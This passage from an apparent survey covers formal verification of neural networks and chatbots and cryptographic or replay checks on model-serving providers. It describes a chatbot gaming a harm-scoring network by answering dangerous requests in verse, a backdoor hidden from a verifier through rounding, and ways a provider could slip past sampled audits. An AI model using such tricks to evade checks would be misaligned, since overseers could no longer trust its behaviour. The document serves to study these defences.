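The robustness proof is simple because the model has no final normalisation. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the weight vectors that turn the final vector into the scores for the correct and the wrong quote. If each entry of the final vector can change by up to $\epsilon$, the gap between the scores can shrink by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |u_{1,i} - u_{2,i}|$. The choice cannot change if the original gap is larger than that. On the least robust prompt, this holds for $\epsilon$ up to about 0.015. The full set of checks took 67 seconds.

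These results compare only two tokens, so some other token could still score higher than both. They also cover only the prompts on the list, because the software has to work out separately for each prompt which positions the program head selects and which side of zero every neuron is on. Somani reports that the solver found a counterexample on a short input outside the list.

Somani acknowledges that running the model is enough to check its choices for a list this short. The solver adds the robustness result, which covers infinitely many vectors, but those vectors are internal values and need not correspond to any text.

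Somani also removed both program heads from the full model, which still chose the right quote on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The model evidently has another route to the answer, which existed before the programs were inserted. A proof that the circuit works therefore does not show that the model relies on it. In earlier attempts, where training could adjust all the weights, the model recovered its accuracy by bypassing the programs.

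The omitted parts of the model could also override a correct circuit. The robustness result would rule this out if they changed each entry of the final vector by less than 0.015. They almost certainly change the entries by much more than that, because the entries typically vary by about 0.3 near the output. The best evidence about the whole model is that it chose the right quote every time when Somani ran it on all 1,280 prompts.

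### Giving the verified part control of the output

A proof about a small part is much more useful if the rest of the system cannot override that part. The verification competition's safeNLP benchmark has two sentence classifiers meant for this kind of role. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. Ladner and colleagues report the benchmark proposers' suggestion that verified models could screen inputs to larger systems.

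Suppose a chatbot sends every message through the first classifier. If the classifier flags the message as asking whether the chatbot is human, the program returns a fixed sentence saying that it is not, without running the language model. A proof that the classifier flags every vector in some region therefore guarantees that the whole system gives this reply to any message whose vector lies in that region, even if the language model has billions of unverified weights.

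The weak point is that an unverified transformer converts the message into the vector. *ANTONIO* (2023), which describes the tool behind the benchmark, reports that this transformer outputs 384 numbers. The classifier takes only 30 as input, so the proof doesn't cover the reduction from 384 to 30 either.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. In one of their examples, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the vector for the new sentence falls inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

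Smaller regions reduce this risk but contain fewer of the phrasings that users will type. Casadio and colleagues found that regions built around paraphrases were easier to verify than simple balls around single sentences, and contained more new phrasings. They recommend reporting how many new paraphrases and how many sentences with the wrong meaning fall inside the verified regions.

The benchmark's specifications also cover only one kind of error. Each requires the classifier to answer "positive" throughout a box, so a classifier that always answers "positive" would pass every check. Used as a filter, that classifier would make the chatbot reply to every message by saying it is a machine. An operator would need separate evidence that the filter lets ordinary messages through.

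An operator can at least tell when the guarantee applies. Checking whether a vector lies in a box takes 60 comparisons, so even 1,000 boxes add very little work to each request. The system could treat messages outside every verified box more cautiously, for example by adding the disclosure anyway.

A filter on the language model's replies can be even simpler. A few lines of ordinary code can guarantee that no reply contains any phrase on a list, provided that every reply passes through them. The guarantee does not cover replies that express the same thing in other words. Catching those would require another classifier that judges meaning, which would have the same embedding gap.

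## Does a proof about the model cover the system people use?

A proof about the model usually covers only part of the system people use. Most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds almost every result, and rounding can change an answer. Engineers have several ways to handle this, though the thorough ones take a lot of computation. Specifying what to prove is harder. People want to know whether a chatbot's answers are harmless, but nobody has expressed that as a statement a verifier could prove.

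According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), any proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal object and the deployed system. Engineers verifying a small aircraft controller have a fair chance of checking all of these, but a company serving a language model over the internet has trouble checking most of them.

### Rounding and the order of addition

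Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real hardware does the same thing with more digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, keeps between two and three. A graphics card splits a long sum among many small processors, and the split can depend on the card, the software version and the number of requests in progress. Two machines can therefore compute slightly different outputs from the same weights and input.

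A difference in the seventh digit rarely matters unless the top two scores are almost equal. But someone can design a network so that it does matter. Take a neuron that adds three numbers, where $x$ lies between 0.6 and 1:

$$16{,}777{,}216 + x - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

The exact answer is $x$, but in the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart. A machine that adds from left to right rounds the first sum back to 16,777,216 and ends with 0, while one that cancels the two large numbers first ends with $x$. If this neuron has a large weight towards the wrong class, the same network can classify an image correctly on one machine and incorrectly on the other.

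Researchers have used tricks like this against real verifiers. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, combined weights of very different sizes to hide a backdoor from a verifier that was complete in theory. A tiny random change to the weights defeated that attack. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, also attacked unmodified image classifiers. They looked for images that a complete verifier could only just prove robust, and found permitted changes to them that still changed the classifier's answer.

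### Rounding in the verifier and rounding in the network

The verifier is a program too, so it makes rounding errors of its own. If the true upper bound on some output is 0.1004 and the verifier rounds it to 0.100, it may wrongly declare that the output never exceeds 0.1. The standard remedy is to round outwards (upper bounds up and lower bounds down), which makes the bounds slightly wider but keeps them correct. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce a statement by PyRAT's developers that the tool remains sound despite the rounding in floating-point arithmetic.

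Outward rounding gives a correct statement about the exact network, but the machine runs a slightly different one. In the example, a verifier that cancels the large numbers first proves that the neuron's result lies between 0.6 and 1. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the machine that adds from left to right gets 0. A verifier that adds from left to right and rounds outwards gets a range from 0 to 2, which includes both machines' results.

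Szász and colleagues (2025) centre *No Soundness in the Real World* on this distinction. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. To cover the deployed network, a verifier has to model the order and precision the hardware uses, or every order it might use, and Szász and colleagues argue that this takes much more computation.

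An operator could instead require the proof to leave a margin for rounding error. If rounding can never move a score by more than $\eta$, a top score proven to lead by more than $2\eta$ stays on top on every machine. The provable value of $\eta$ can be tiny for a small network, but may be far too large to be useful for a deep transformer.

*Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the relative rounding error of a transformer with a single attention head per layer. The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. For example, if each layer multiplied the error by 1.5, a 32-bit rounding error of about 0.000006% would reach 66% after 40 layers.

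Typical errors are much smaller. In simulations with 5,000 random sets of weights, the average error grew almost exponentially, but the median was orders of magnitude lower because a few very large errors pulled up the average. Trained models may behave differently from random ones. A proof has to cover the rare large errors as well as the typical ones.

The analysis also suggests design choices that would reduce the problem. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from each entry, which loses precision when the two are close. A machine that keeps three digits stores both 10.01 and 10.00 as 10.0 and computes a difference of zero. The variant that Llama models use doesn't subtract the average, and it appears to be more stable. Budzinskiy and colleagues also recommend computing attention scores and softmax in higher precision. Their main aim was to make training more stable, but an operator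 who wanted a provable margin would have reason to use higher precision too.

### Disputed counterexamples and wrong verdicts

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a verification competition. In 2025, some tools submitted counterexamples with outputs that were missing or did not match what the reference software computed from the same input. The organisers ignored the submitted outputs and recomputed them all.

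Earlier contests had also allowed small violations of the constraints, so the rules could have accepted both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it. For example, the output of the two-neuron network never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the judges allowed an error of 0.0001 in the inputs, one tool could prove this property while another submitted $x_1 = 1.0001$ and $x_2 = 0$, for which the output is 2.0002, as a counterexample.

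Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter 2026 rule. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the judges run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible, but that they can still depend on the machine. An input very close to the boundary could pass under one way of running the network and fail under another.

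The organisers also counted incorrect results in the main track, including cases in which a tool reported a violation but supplied no counterexample.

| Tool | Accepted answers | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
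| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The other five tools, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Agate's developer describes it as an early implementation and a work in progress, so its 955 errors are weak evidence about the field. Its 254 accepted answers were all proofs, not counterexamples, so many of the errors may be reported violations whose counterexamples were missing or unusable. Excluding Agate, the tools had 180 errors and about 24,000 accepted answers, an error rate below 1%. NeuralSAT and nnenum account for most of those errors, with rates of around 3% and 4%.

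These figures don't show how many proofs were false. A missing counterexample is a reporting failure and may have nothing to do with soundness. But a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and on the hardest problems perhaps no other tool can.

Benchmarks with known answers help expose false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team's SoundnessBench contains small networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient-based search. If a tool reports a proof for one of these instances, it must be wrong, even if no competitor can find the counterexample. The contest organisers plan to explore using known answers like these as ground truth in future.

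A stronger remedy is to require a certificate that a separate program can check. The earlier claim that the two-neuron network's output $y$ never exceeds 2.5 can be certified case by case. When both sums are positive, $y = 2x_1$, so multiplying the constraint $x_1 \le 1$ by 2 gives $y \le 2$, which rules out a counterexample. The certificate for this case consists of the constraint and the multiplier 2. A short program can check this step with exact fractions, without relying on the verifier's calculations. It then checks the other cases the same way and confirms that together the cases cover every input.

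A proof that splits into a million cases needs a certificate with a million entries, so certificates for difficult problems can be very long. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory certificates a longer-term goal. A certificate would expose bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it normally covers the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so it would not account for rounding in the deployed network.

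### The software around the network

Operators also change networks before deploying them, often storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding a weight of 0.33 to the nearest sixteenth, for example, gives 0.3125, a change of about 5%. A proof about the original network doesn't cover the compressed one, so the operator has to verify the compressed version or prove that the two are equivalent. Other software splits the text into tokens, adds the company's own instructions and picks each token from the model's probabilities. A fault in any of these steps can change the answer even if the network works as intended.

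Formal methods may be more practical for the software that serves a model than for the model's weights. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project that aims to build such software with machine-checked guarantees. The software must isolate customers from one another when their requests share a graphics card, and it should prevent attackers from bringing the service down. ARIA, a British research funding agency, pays for the project through its Safeguarded AI programme.

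If Keystone succeeds, operators could rule out some serious failures, but a server that works correctly will still deliver any harmful answers the model produces.

### What could anyone prove about a chatbot?

Some properties of a chatbot are easy to prove. Softmax produces probabilities between 0 and 1. If the surrounding program stops generation after 500 tokens, no answer is longer than that. A filter can guarantee that listed phrases never reach the user. None of these proofs depends on what the model has learned.

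A useful property of the model itself is much harder to state. Suppose the specification is that the chatbot never writes out a particular recipe for a nerve agent. If the program draws tokens from the full softmax distribution, every model violates this specification, because softmax gives every token, and therefore any text, a positive probability. (In practice, rounding may set the smallest probabilities to zero.) A bound on the probability would make more sense. But a user could paste in the recipe and ask the chatbot to repeat it, and a model that follows instructions well might do so. The specification would need an exception for text that the user already has, and perhaps another for translations of that text.

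Local robustness involves only arithmetic, so a program can check the condition for any given input. The property that people actually want from a chatbot looks just as simple. If $f(p)$ is the chatbot's answer to a prompt $p$, it reads

$$\forall p:\; \text{Harmless}(p, f(p)),$$

but somebody still has to define "Harmless".

One possible definition of harmlessness uses a second network, $g$, that scores answers for harm. It requires $g(p, f(p)) < 0.5$ for every prompt $p$, where $f(p)$ is the chatbot's answer. A verifier could in principle prove this formal statement, but the proof would guarantee harmless answers only if $g$ scores harm correctly. Suppose $g$ scores harmful instructions below 0.5 when they are in verse. A chatbot that answers every dangerous request in verse would then satisfy the specification, and training a chatbot until it passes could push it towards such answers.

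Harm also depends on facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppose a nurse and a person who intends to overdose type the same question about the maximum safe dose of paracetamol. The chatbot cannot treat them differently, and no condition on prompts and answers can separate the two cases. Accuracy depends on outside facts too. A correct answer about a museum's opening hours can become wrong next month even though the model's weights stay the same. A true statement can also mislead people when someone posts it out of context, which the developer cannot foresee.

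A specification that covers a narrower risk could avoid these difficulties. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a June keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, rejects the common view that formal methods are too rigid or unscalable for frontier AI. The talk presented methods for certifying properties such as secure code generation and catastrophic risks in conversation. According to the abstract, these methods give stronger generalisation guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

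A generalisation guarantee usually concerns how a system will perform on new cases of a specified kind, so it is closer to a statistical certificate than to a proof about every conversation. Someone still has to decide which answers count as catastrophic. This may be manageable for code, where a specification can forbid, for example, passing a user's text unchecked into a database command. Conversation is less likely to have such clear rules.

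### Proposals to prove that AI systems are safe

Some researchers hope to prove much more than this. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop an attack in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. For example, a DNA synthesiser would make only sequences that came with a proof of safety. *Position*, a 2025 paper, calls formal methods the principled foundation of safe AI and says they give stronger grounds for trust than intuition or testing.

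The best argument for this approach is that a proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of. Testers look for failures they can imagine, and a more intelligent system might find others. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues that a proof can rule out many kinds of subversion without anticipating the specific methods, and so may be the strongest protection against superintelligent systems, if people manage to write the right specification.

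*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), sets out a general framework. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a bound on risk. In simplified notation, the verifier proves

$$P_W(\text{harm}) \le \delta,$$

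where $P_W$ is the probability according to the world model $W$. To apply this to the real world, someone also needs to know how wrong $W$ might be. If it misjudges the probability of any event by at most $d$, then

$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{harm}) \le \delta + d.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million and $d$ is 1%, the real-world guarantee is just over 1%. A better proof can reduce $\delta$, but only observation and experiment can justify a smaller $d$. So the final figure is partly an empirical estimate, even if the proof is correct.

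Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Developers who adopt the framework must still convince others that the world model matches reality, so he thinks they have moved the problem without solving it. He would rather they spent the time working out which threats they face and why each would or wouldn't be serious. He still considers formal verification valuable as one approach among several.

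Moving the problem to an explicit world model can still be worthwhile, because scientists can inspect the model, test its parts separately and argue about its assumptions, which they can't easily do with billions of weights. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can build a good enough world model for the risk in question.

DNA synthesis shows how the difficulty of a proof depends on the property specified. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders of the proposals answer that this property is unnecessarily broad. They have in mind narrower ones, such as that a synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials.

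The narrow version does look feasible. A program could refuse any order that shares a stretch of 50 letters with a listed genome, and engineers could prove that it always does. But different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. A protein of 100 amino acids, each of which can be encoded in about three ways, has around $10^{47}$ possible sequences. The program would therefore have to compare proteins as well as letters, which is still a precise task. It would still miss dangerous sequences that are not on the list, and it could not stop customers who use another machine. The broad property would cover new pathogens too, but proving it would require a model of human biology.

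Space engineers have worked with this limitation for years. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to check the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, for internal faults. They did not use it to try to prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%, which is a valuable improvement but still leaves a large risk.

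### What if proofs were free?

Mike Dodds writes at the start of the June 2025 Galois essay *Specifications Don't Exist* that "some things are difficult, and some things are merely expensive." This distinction helps sort the objections to formal verification in AI safety. One way to apply it is to imagine a program that could settle any precise mathematical question instantly and for free.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify would no longer apply. Most of the difficulty with rounding would also disappear, because rounding follows exact rules. Someone would still have to specify for the program which chip and software the operator uses, and in what order they add numbers.

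Proofs about ordinary software are already getting easier to produce. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports that an AI model proved security properties of compiled code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes ARIA's call for proposals as saying that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". It doesn't matter much that an AI wrote a proof if a separate program checks it.

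Specifications don't benefit in the same way. *Accountable partial understanding* says AI can suggest them, but a person still has to judge whether they express what people want, which no proof checker can do. An AI asked to define harmlessness would also lack facts about who will read the answer and what they will do with it.

The free program couldn't supply measurements either. To predict what a new virus would do to a person, it would need a description of that person's body as well as the laws of biology. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about a billion terabytes. Models of public opinion or of an economy have similar gaps, and there it isn't even clear what to measure.

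Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers can avoid the problem by using AI only to write verified software. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks it does best, so some unverified systems would remain in use. He adds that a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent once someone runs it in a loop that automatically carries out its suggestions. If proofs took no effort to produce, verified software would be easier to make, which would weaken the first argument somewhat but hardly affect the second.

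*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, by an advocate of formal methods, makes much the same distinction. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. The essay recommends using proofs to harden infrastructure, such as the software that protects remote logins. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) likewise announced that a newsletter that began with Guaranteed Safe AI would concentrate more explicitly on AI security. Specifications are easier to write in security because "nobody gets in without the key" is much closer to a mathematical statement than "the answer is harmless".

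Even a perfect proof covers only a particular set of weights, and the user of an online chatbot can't see which weights the company is running. Inspectors could check, but they would need continuing access to the company's hardware, code and model, which would create security risks. Cryptography offers a way to check part of this from outside, by tying each answer to the weights that produced it.

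## Can a user check that an answer was computed as promised?

A provider can prove cryptographically that an answer came from a particular model, but the proof often takes minutes even for a small language model. In a 2026 test on a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers proved only five of the computation's 163 parts. If the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can recompute a sample of answers and compare the results, which takes far less computation than a proof. These methods show only that the promised model gave an answer, not that the answer is right.

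*NanoZK* (2026) lists three ways a provider can save money by breaking its promise: running a cheaper model, storing the weights with fewer bits, and returning an old answer from a cache. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company could show auditors an unbiased model and give its users a biased one.

Providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. Some of these services were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on rough statistics of how the model calls tools.

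### How a proof of inference works

The provider first commits to the model's weights by publishing a short string computed from them. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that a good commitment is hiding, so the string reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, so the provider can't later find different weights that fit it. The provider can use the same commitment for every later request. The commitment doesn't show that the weights belong to the advertised model, so someone still has to confirm that.

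Next, software rewrites the forward pass as additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. Each layer becomes a set of equations that its inputs, weights and outputs must satisfy.

The provider then has to convince the client that all the equations hold, without the client redoing the arithmetic. Many recent systems do this with a method called sum-check. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 1 and 2, its weights are 3 and 4, and the provider claims that the weighted sum is 11. Write each pair of numbers as a straight line that takes the first value at $t = 0$ and the second at $t = 1$. The inputs become $1 + t$ and the weights $3 + t$. Their product is

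$$g(t) = (1 + t)(3 + t) = 3 + 4t + t^2, \qquad g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.$$

The provider sends the coefficients of $g$. The client checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 11$, picks a random number $r$, and checks that $g(r) = (1 + r)(3 + r)$. A provider who claimed 12 would have to send a different polynomial, such as $3 + 5t + t^2$. At $r = 5$ this gives 53, while the two lines give $6 \times 8 = 48$. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and the client picks $r$ from more than $10^{76}$ numbers, so a false claim would almost certainly fail the check.

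Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds. At the end, the client needs the value of the weights' polynomial at one random point. The provider supplies that value with evidence that it is consistent with the commitment, so the client never needs the weights.

*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the GKR protocol, which applies sum-check to a whole network. The protocol starts with a claim about the final output, reduces it to a claim about the previous layer, and repeats this until it reaches the input, which the client knows. To avoid a long exchange of messages, the provider can derive each random number from a hash of everything sent so far and deliver the proof as one file.

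### Why softmax and rounding are expensive

Whole numbers can represent fractions if the software scales them up. With a scale of 1,000, the numbers 0.33 and 1.13 become 330 and 1,130. Their product is 372,900, which is in millionths, so the software has to divide by 1,000 and round to 373 before the next layer. Addition and multiplication can't express rounding directly. The provider therefore supplies the quotient and the remainder and proves that

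$$372{,}900 = 1{,}000 \times 373 - 100, \qquad |{-100}| \le 500.$$

Without the limit on the remainder, the provider could choose any quotient and use the remainder to make up the difference. Every rounded number in the forward pass needs evidence of this kind. For eight tokens in one block of a 32-million-parameter model, the provider in Liang and colleagues' work supplies about 260,000 whole numbers, nearly all of them intermediate results.

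Softmax requires exponentials, and normalisation requires square roots and division. Proof systems usually handle these with a lookup table of permitted inputs and their correct outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. Each extra bit of input precision doubles the table, so 12-bit inputs need 4,096 rows and 24-bit inputs need nearly 17 million. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) name nonlinear operations and the conversion of real-valued arithmetic as major sources of overhead, and warn that the conversion can also lose precision.

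In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) found that this loss made the language model TinyLlama produce nonsense when they kept only 12 bits for the vector to which every layer adds its result. With about 24 bits the model worked again, but it chose the same token as the ordinary version at only about 85% of 334,705 positions. A valid proof therefore applies to a whole-number copy of the model, and someone has to measure separately how closely it matches the original.

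Liang and colleagues change the model so that the proof takes less computation. Their transformer computes mostly with polynomials. Attention and normalisation still need scaling factors, which enter the proof as given numbers and aren't verified. The proof also doesn't cover converting tokens into vectors or making the final choice of a token.

### What proofs cost in 2026

Early proofs for large models were far too slow for a live service. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model and another 986 seconds for commitments. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

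Newer systems save time by proving a finished text all at once. Because no position depends on later ones, a single pass over the prompt and the answer gives the model's scores at every step. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove a 512-token GPT-2 transcript in about 205 seconds, and a client can check the proof in 0.42 seconds. It also proves a run of a coding assistant in about 100 seconds, including evidence that the results from the assistant's external tools were genuine.

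*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, with checks that take 1 to 3.7 seconds. At the GPT-2 rate, a 500-token answer takes almost three minutes to prove. Spreading the work over several machines raised the throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute. *NanoZK* splits the proof by layer so that machines can prove the layers in parallel. A client can check the proofs for a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds.

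The two papers that give the most detail on the computing resources required used texts of at most eight tokens. The table gives their results, and the proof in its last row covers only a sample of the computation.

| Source | Model | Part proved | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32 million parameters | 1 of 8 blocks | 41 s | 0.18 s | 19 kB |
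| Liang and colleagues | 124 million | all 12 blocks | 1,093 s | 2.8 s | 287 kB |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | all 47 parts | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 26 MiB |
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 s | 46.3 s | 4.3 MiB |

The hardware and the methods differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Liang and colleagues' proofs also come with much larger files of intermediate results, 2.1 megabytes for the single block and 37 megabytes for the 12 blocks.

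Checking even a short proof can take the client longer than recomputing the answer. For Liang and colleagues' single block, checking took 0.21 seconds, including the time to read the files, while recomputing took 0.09 seconds. The client does avoid storing the weights. The comparison should favor checking more on larger models, where recomputing takes much longer, but the provider's work grows too. Anchuri and colleagues put the overhead of general-purpose proofs at 1,000 times the original computation or more.

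### Proving only a random sample

Lim and Yong reduce the provider's work by requiring proofs for only some parts of each run. Their protocol divides the forward pass into parts, roughly two per layer. The provider runs the model and commits to the values at every boundary between parts, so it can't change them later. After that, a random draw decides which parts the provider has to prove. The provider must also prove the first and last parts every time, because they tie the run to the prompt and the answer.

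On TinyLlama, sealing the run and proving seven of the 47 parts took 277 seconds, or 22% of the time for all 47. The client pays for this saving with a chance of missing a fault. If a fraction $f$ of the parts is wrong, a check of one random part misses the fault with probability $1 - f$. If the client checks $m$ parts independently, all the checks miss with probability $(1 - f)^m$, so

$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1 - f)^m.$$

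Suppose 8 of the 161 parts of the 70-billion-parameter model that can be sampled are wrong, so that $f$ is about 0.05, and the client checks 20 parts. The chance of catching the provider is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The exact figure is 66%, because the protocol never draws the same part twice.

In Lim and Yong's run, the draw selected only three of those 161 parts, so a single faulty part would have been missed 98% of the time. An auditor would need 37 independent draws to have an even chance of finding that same fault, and 160 to have a 95% chance.

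Sampling is much better at catching a provider that cuts costs than one that tampers with a few answers. A provider that runs a different model throughout would get nearly every part of the computation wrong, so even one check would probably expose it. A provider that wants to change a particular answer may be able to falsify one part and compute everything after it honestly. This saves no computation, but the sample will usually miss it. Penalties could make up some of the difference, but with a detection rate of 3 in 161, the fine would have to be more than 53 times the gain from cheating, even if an auditor checked a sample from every request.

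An auditor or a public source of random numbers must also supply the random draw, after the provider has committed to the run. If software derives the draw from the provider's commitments, the provider can falsify a value, see which parts the draw selects, and try other values until the draw misses the faulty parts. Lim and Yong tested this on GPT-2 with two faulty parts out of 25. Ten random checks should catch the fault 65% of the time, but the cheating provider needed three attempts on average to evade them, at 12.5 milliseconds each.

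Sampling speeds up only the proof. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the proof took 21 minutes, but computing the whole-number forward pass took 13.5 hours on a machine without graphics cards. Preparing the model took another 5.4 hours, though the provider has to do this only once. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol in its own network. They acknowledge that even a proof of every part allows small errors in normalisation, and that they haven't shown these errors can never change a token.

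Anchuri and colleagues drop the proofs of arithmetic. The provider commits to the value of every neuron. The client picks a random output neuron, asks for the values that feed into it, and recomputes it with the true weights, which a commitment fixes in advance. The client then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the prompt. It follows a whole path because two models often differ noticeably only in their late layers, so checks on scattered neurons could miss a substitution.

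This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes, but the guarantee is weaker because it rests largely on experiments. Several natural ways of faking the values failed in tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, but a cleverer forgery might succeed. The revealed values also expose information about the model.

A client can also avoid computationally heavy proofs by hiring two providers. If the providers disagree and at least one is honest, the client can find the first step where their computations differ by repeatedly halving the range of steps, then check only that step. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a related two-server protocol that also hides the user's question from both servers. A client can check answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 179 megabytes of local storage,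 instead of the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model. The servers do no work beyond ordinary inference, but the protocol assumes that they don't collude.

### Replaying answers with the same random numbers

If the checker has the weights, the simplest test is to run the model again. Requiring an exact match is too strict because rounding can change the output even when the provider ran the promised model, and a service that samples tokens at random may give a different answer each time. Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' paper, removes most of the variation from sampling by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed.

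Many services choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. Suppose two tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.8, and the seed produces noise of 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so an honest provider returns the second token. Token-DiFR records a gap of 0.3 if the provider returns the first token and zero if it returns the second. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs.

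In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of honest providers' tokens exactly matched the checker's. The provider does no extra work. The checker can process the whole answer in one pass, often at three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it.

The table shows how well the method detected four faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the chance that a batch from the faulty service scores higher than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

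| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attention keys and values stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

Small faults take many tokens to detect because a slightly altered model often matches the original on more than 95% of tokens. Machines that run the promised model correctly can also produce different results, which makes faults harder to detect. When the checker used the same type of hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature, the setting that controls how much noise the service adds.

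A simpler test measures the average probability the model assigns to the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues got a compressed model past this test by adjusting its temperature until the average looked normal, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression. However, Token-DiFR requires more access, because the checker must have the weights, the seed and the exact procedure for choosing tokens. Users can therefore apply it to open models, but for closed models they would have to rely on the company or an auditor with access to the weights.

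A user can run some checks without the provider's help. At a temperature of zero, the service always picks the highest-scoring token, so the user doesn't need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at this setting to each of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Two gave results consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two of these used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the proper model only when the temperature is zero.

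A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens. The provider has to record and send these copies. They show only that the model processed the text, so a provider could write any answer, run the correct model over it, and pass the check.

An operator worried that a service is consistently wrong will find it far more practical to replay a few thousand tokens than to prove every answer. But replaying randomly chosen answers will probably miss a single altered one.

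### Proving a property of a hidden model

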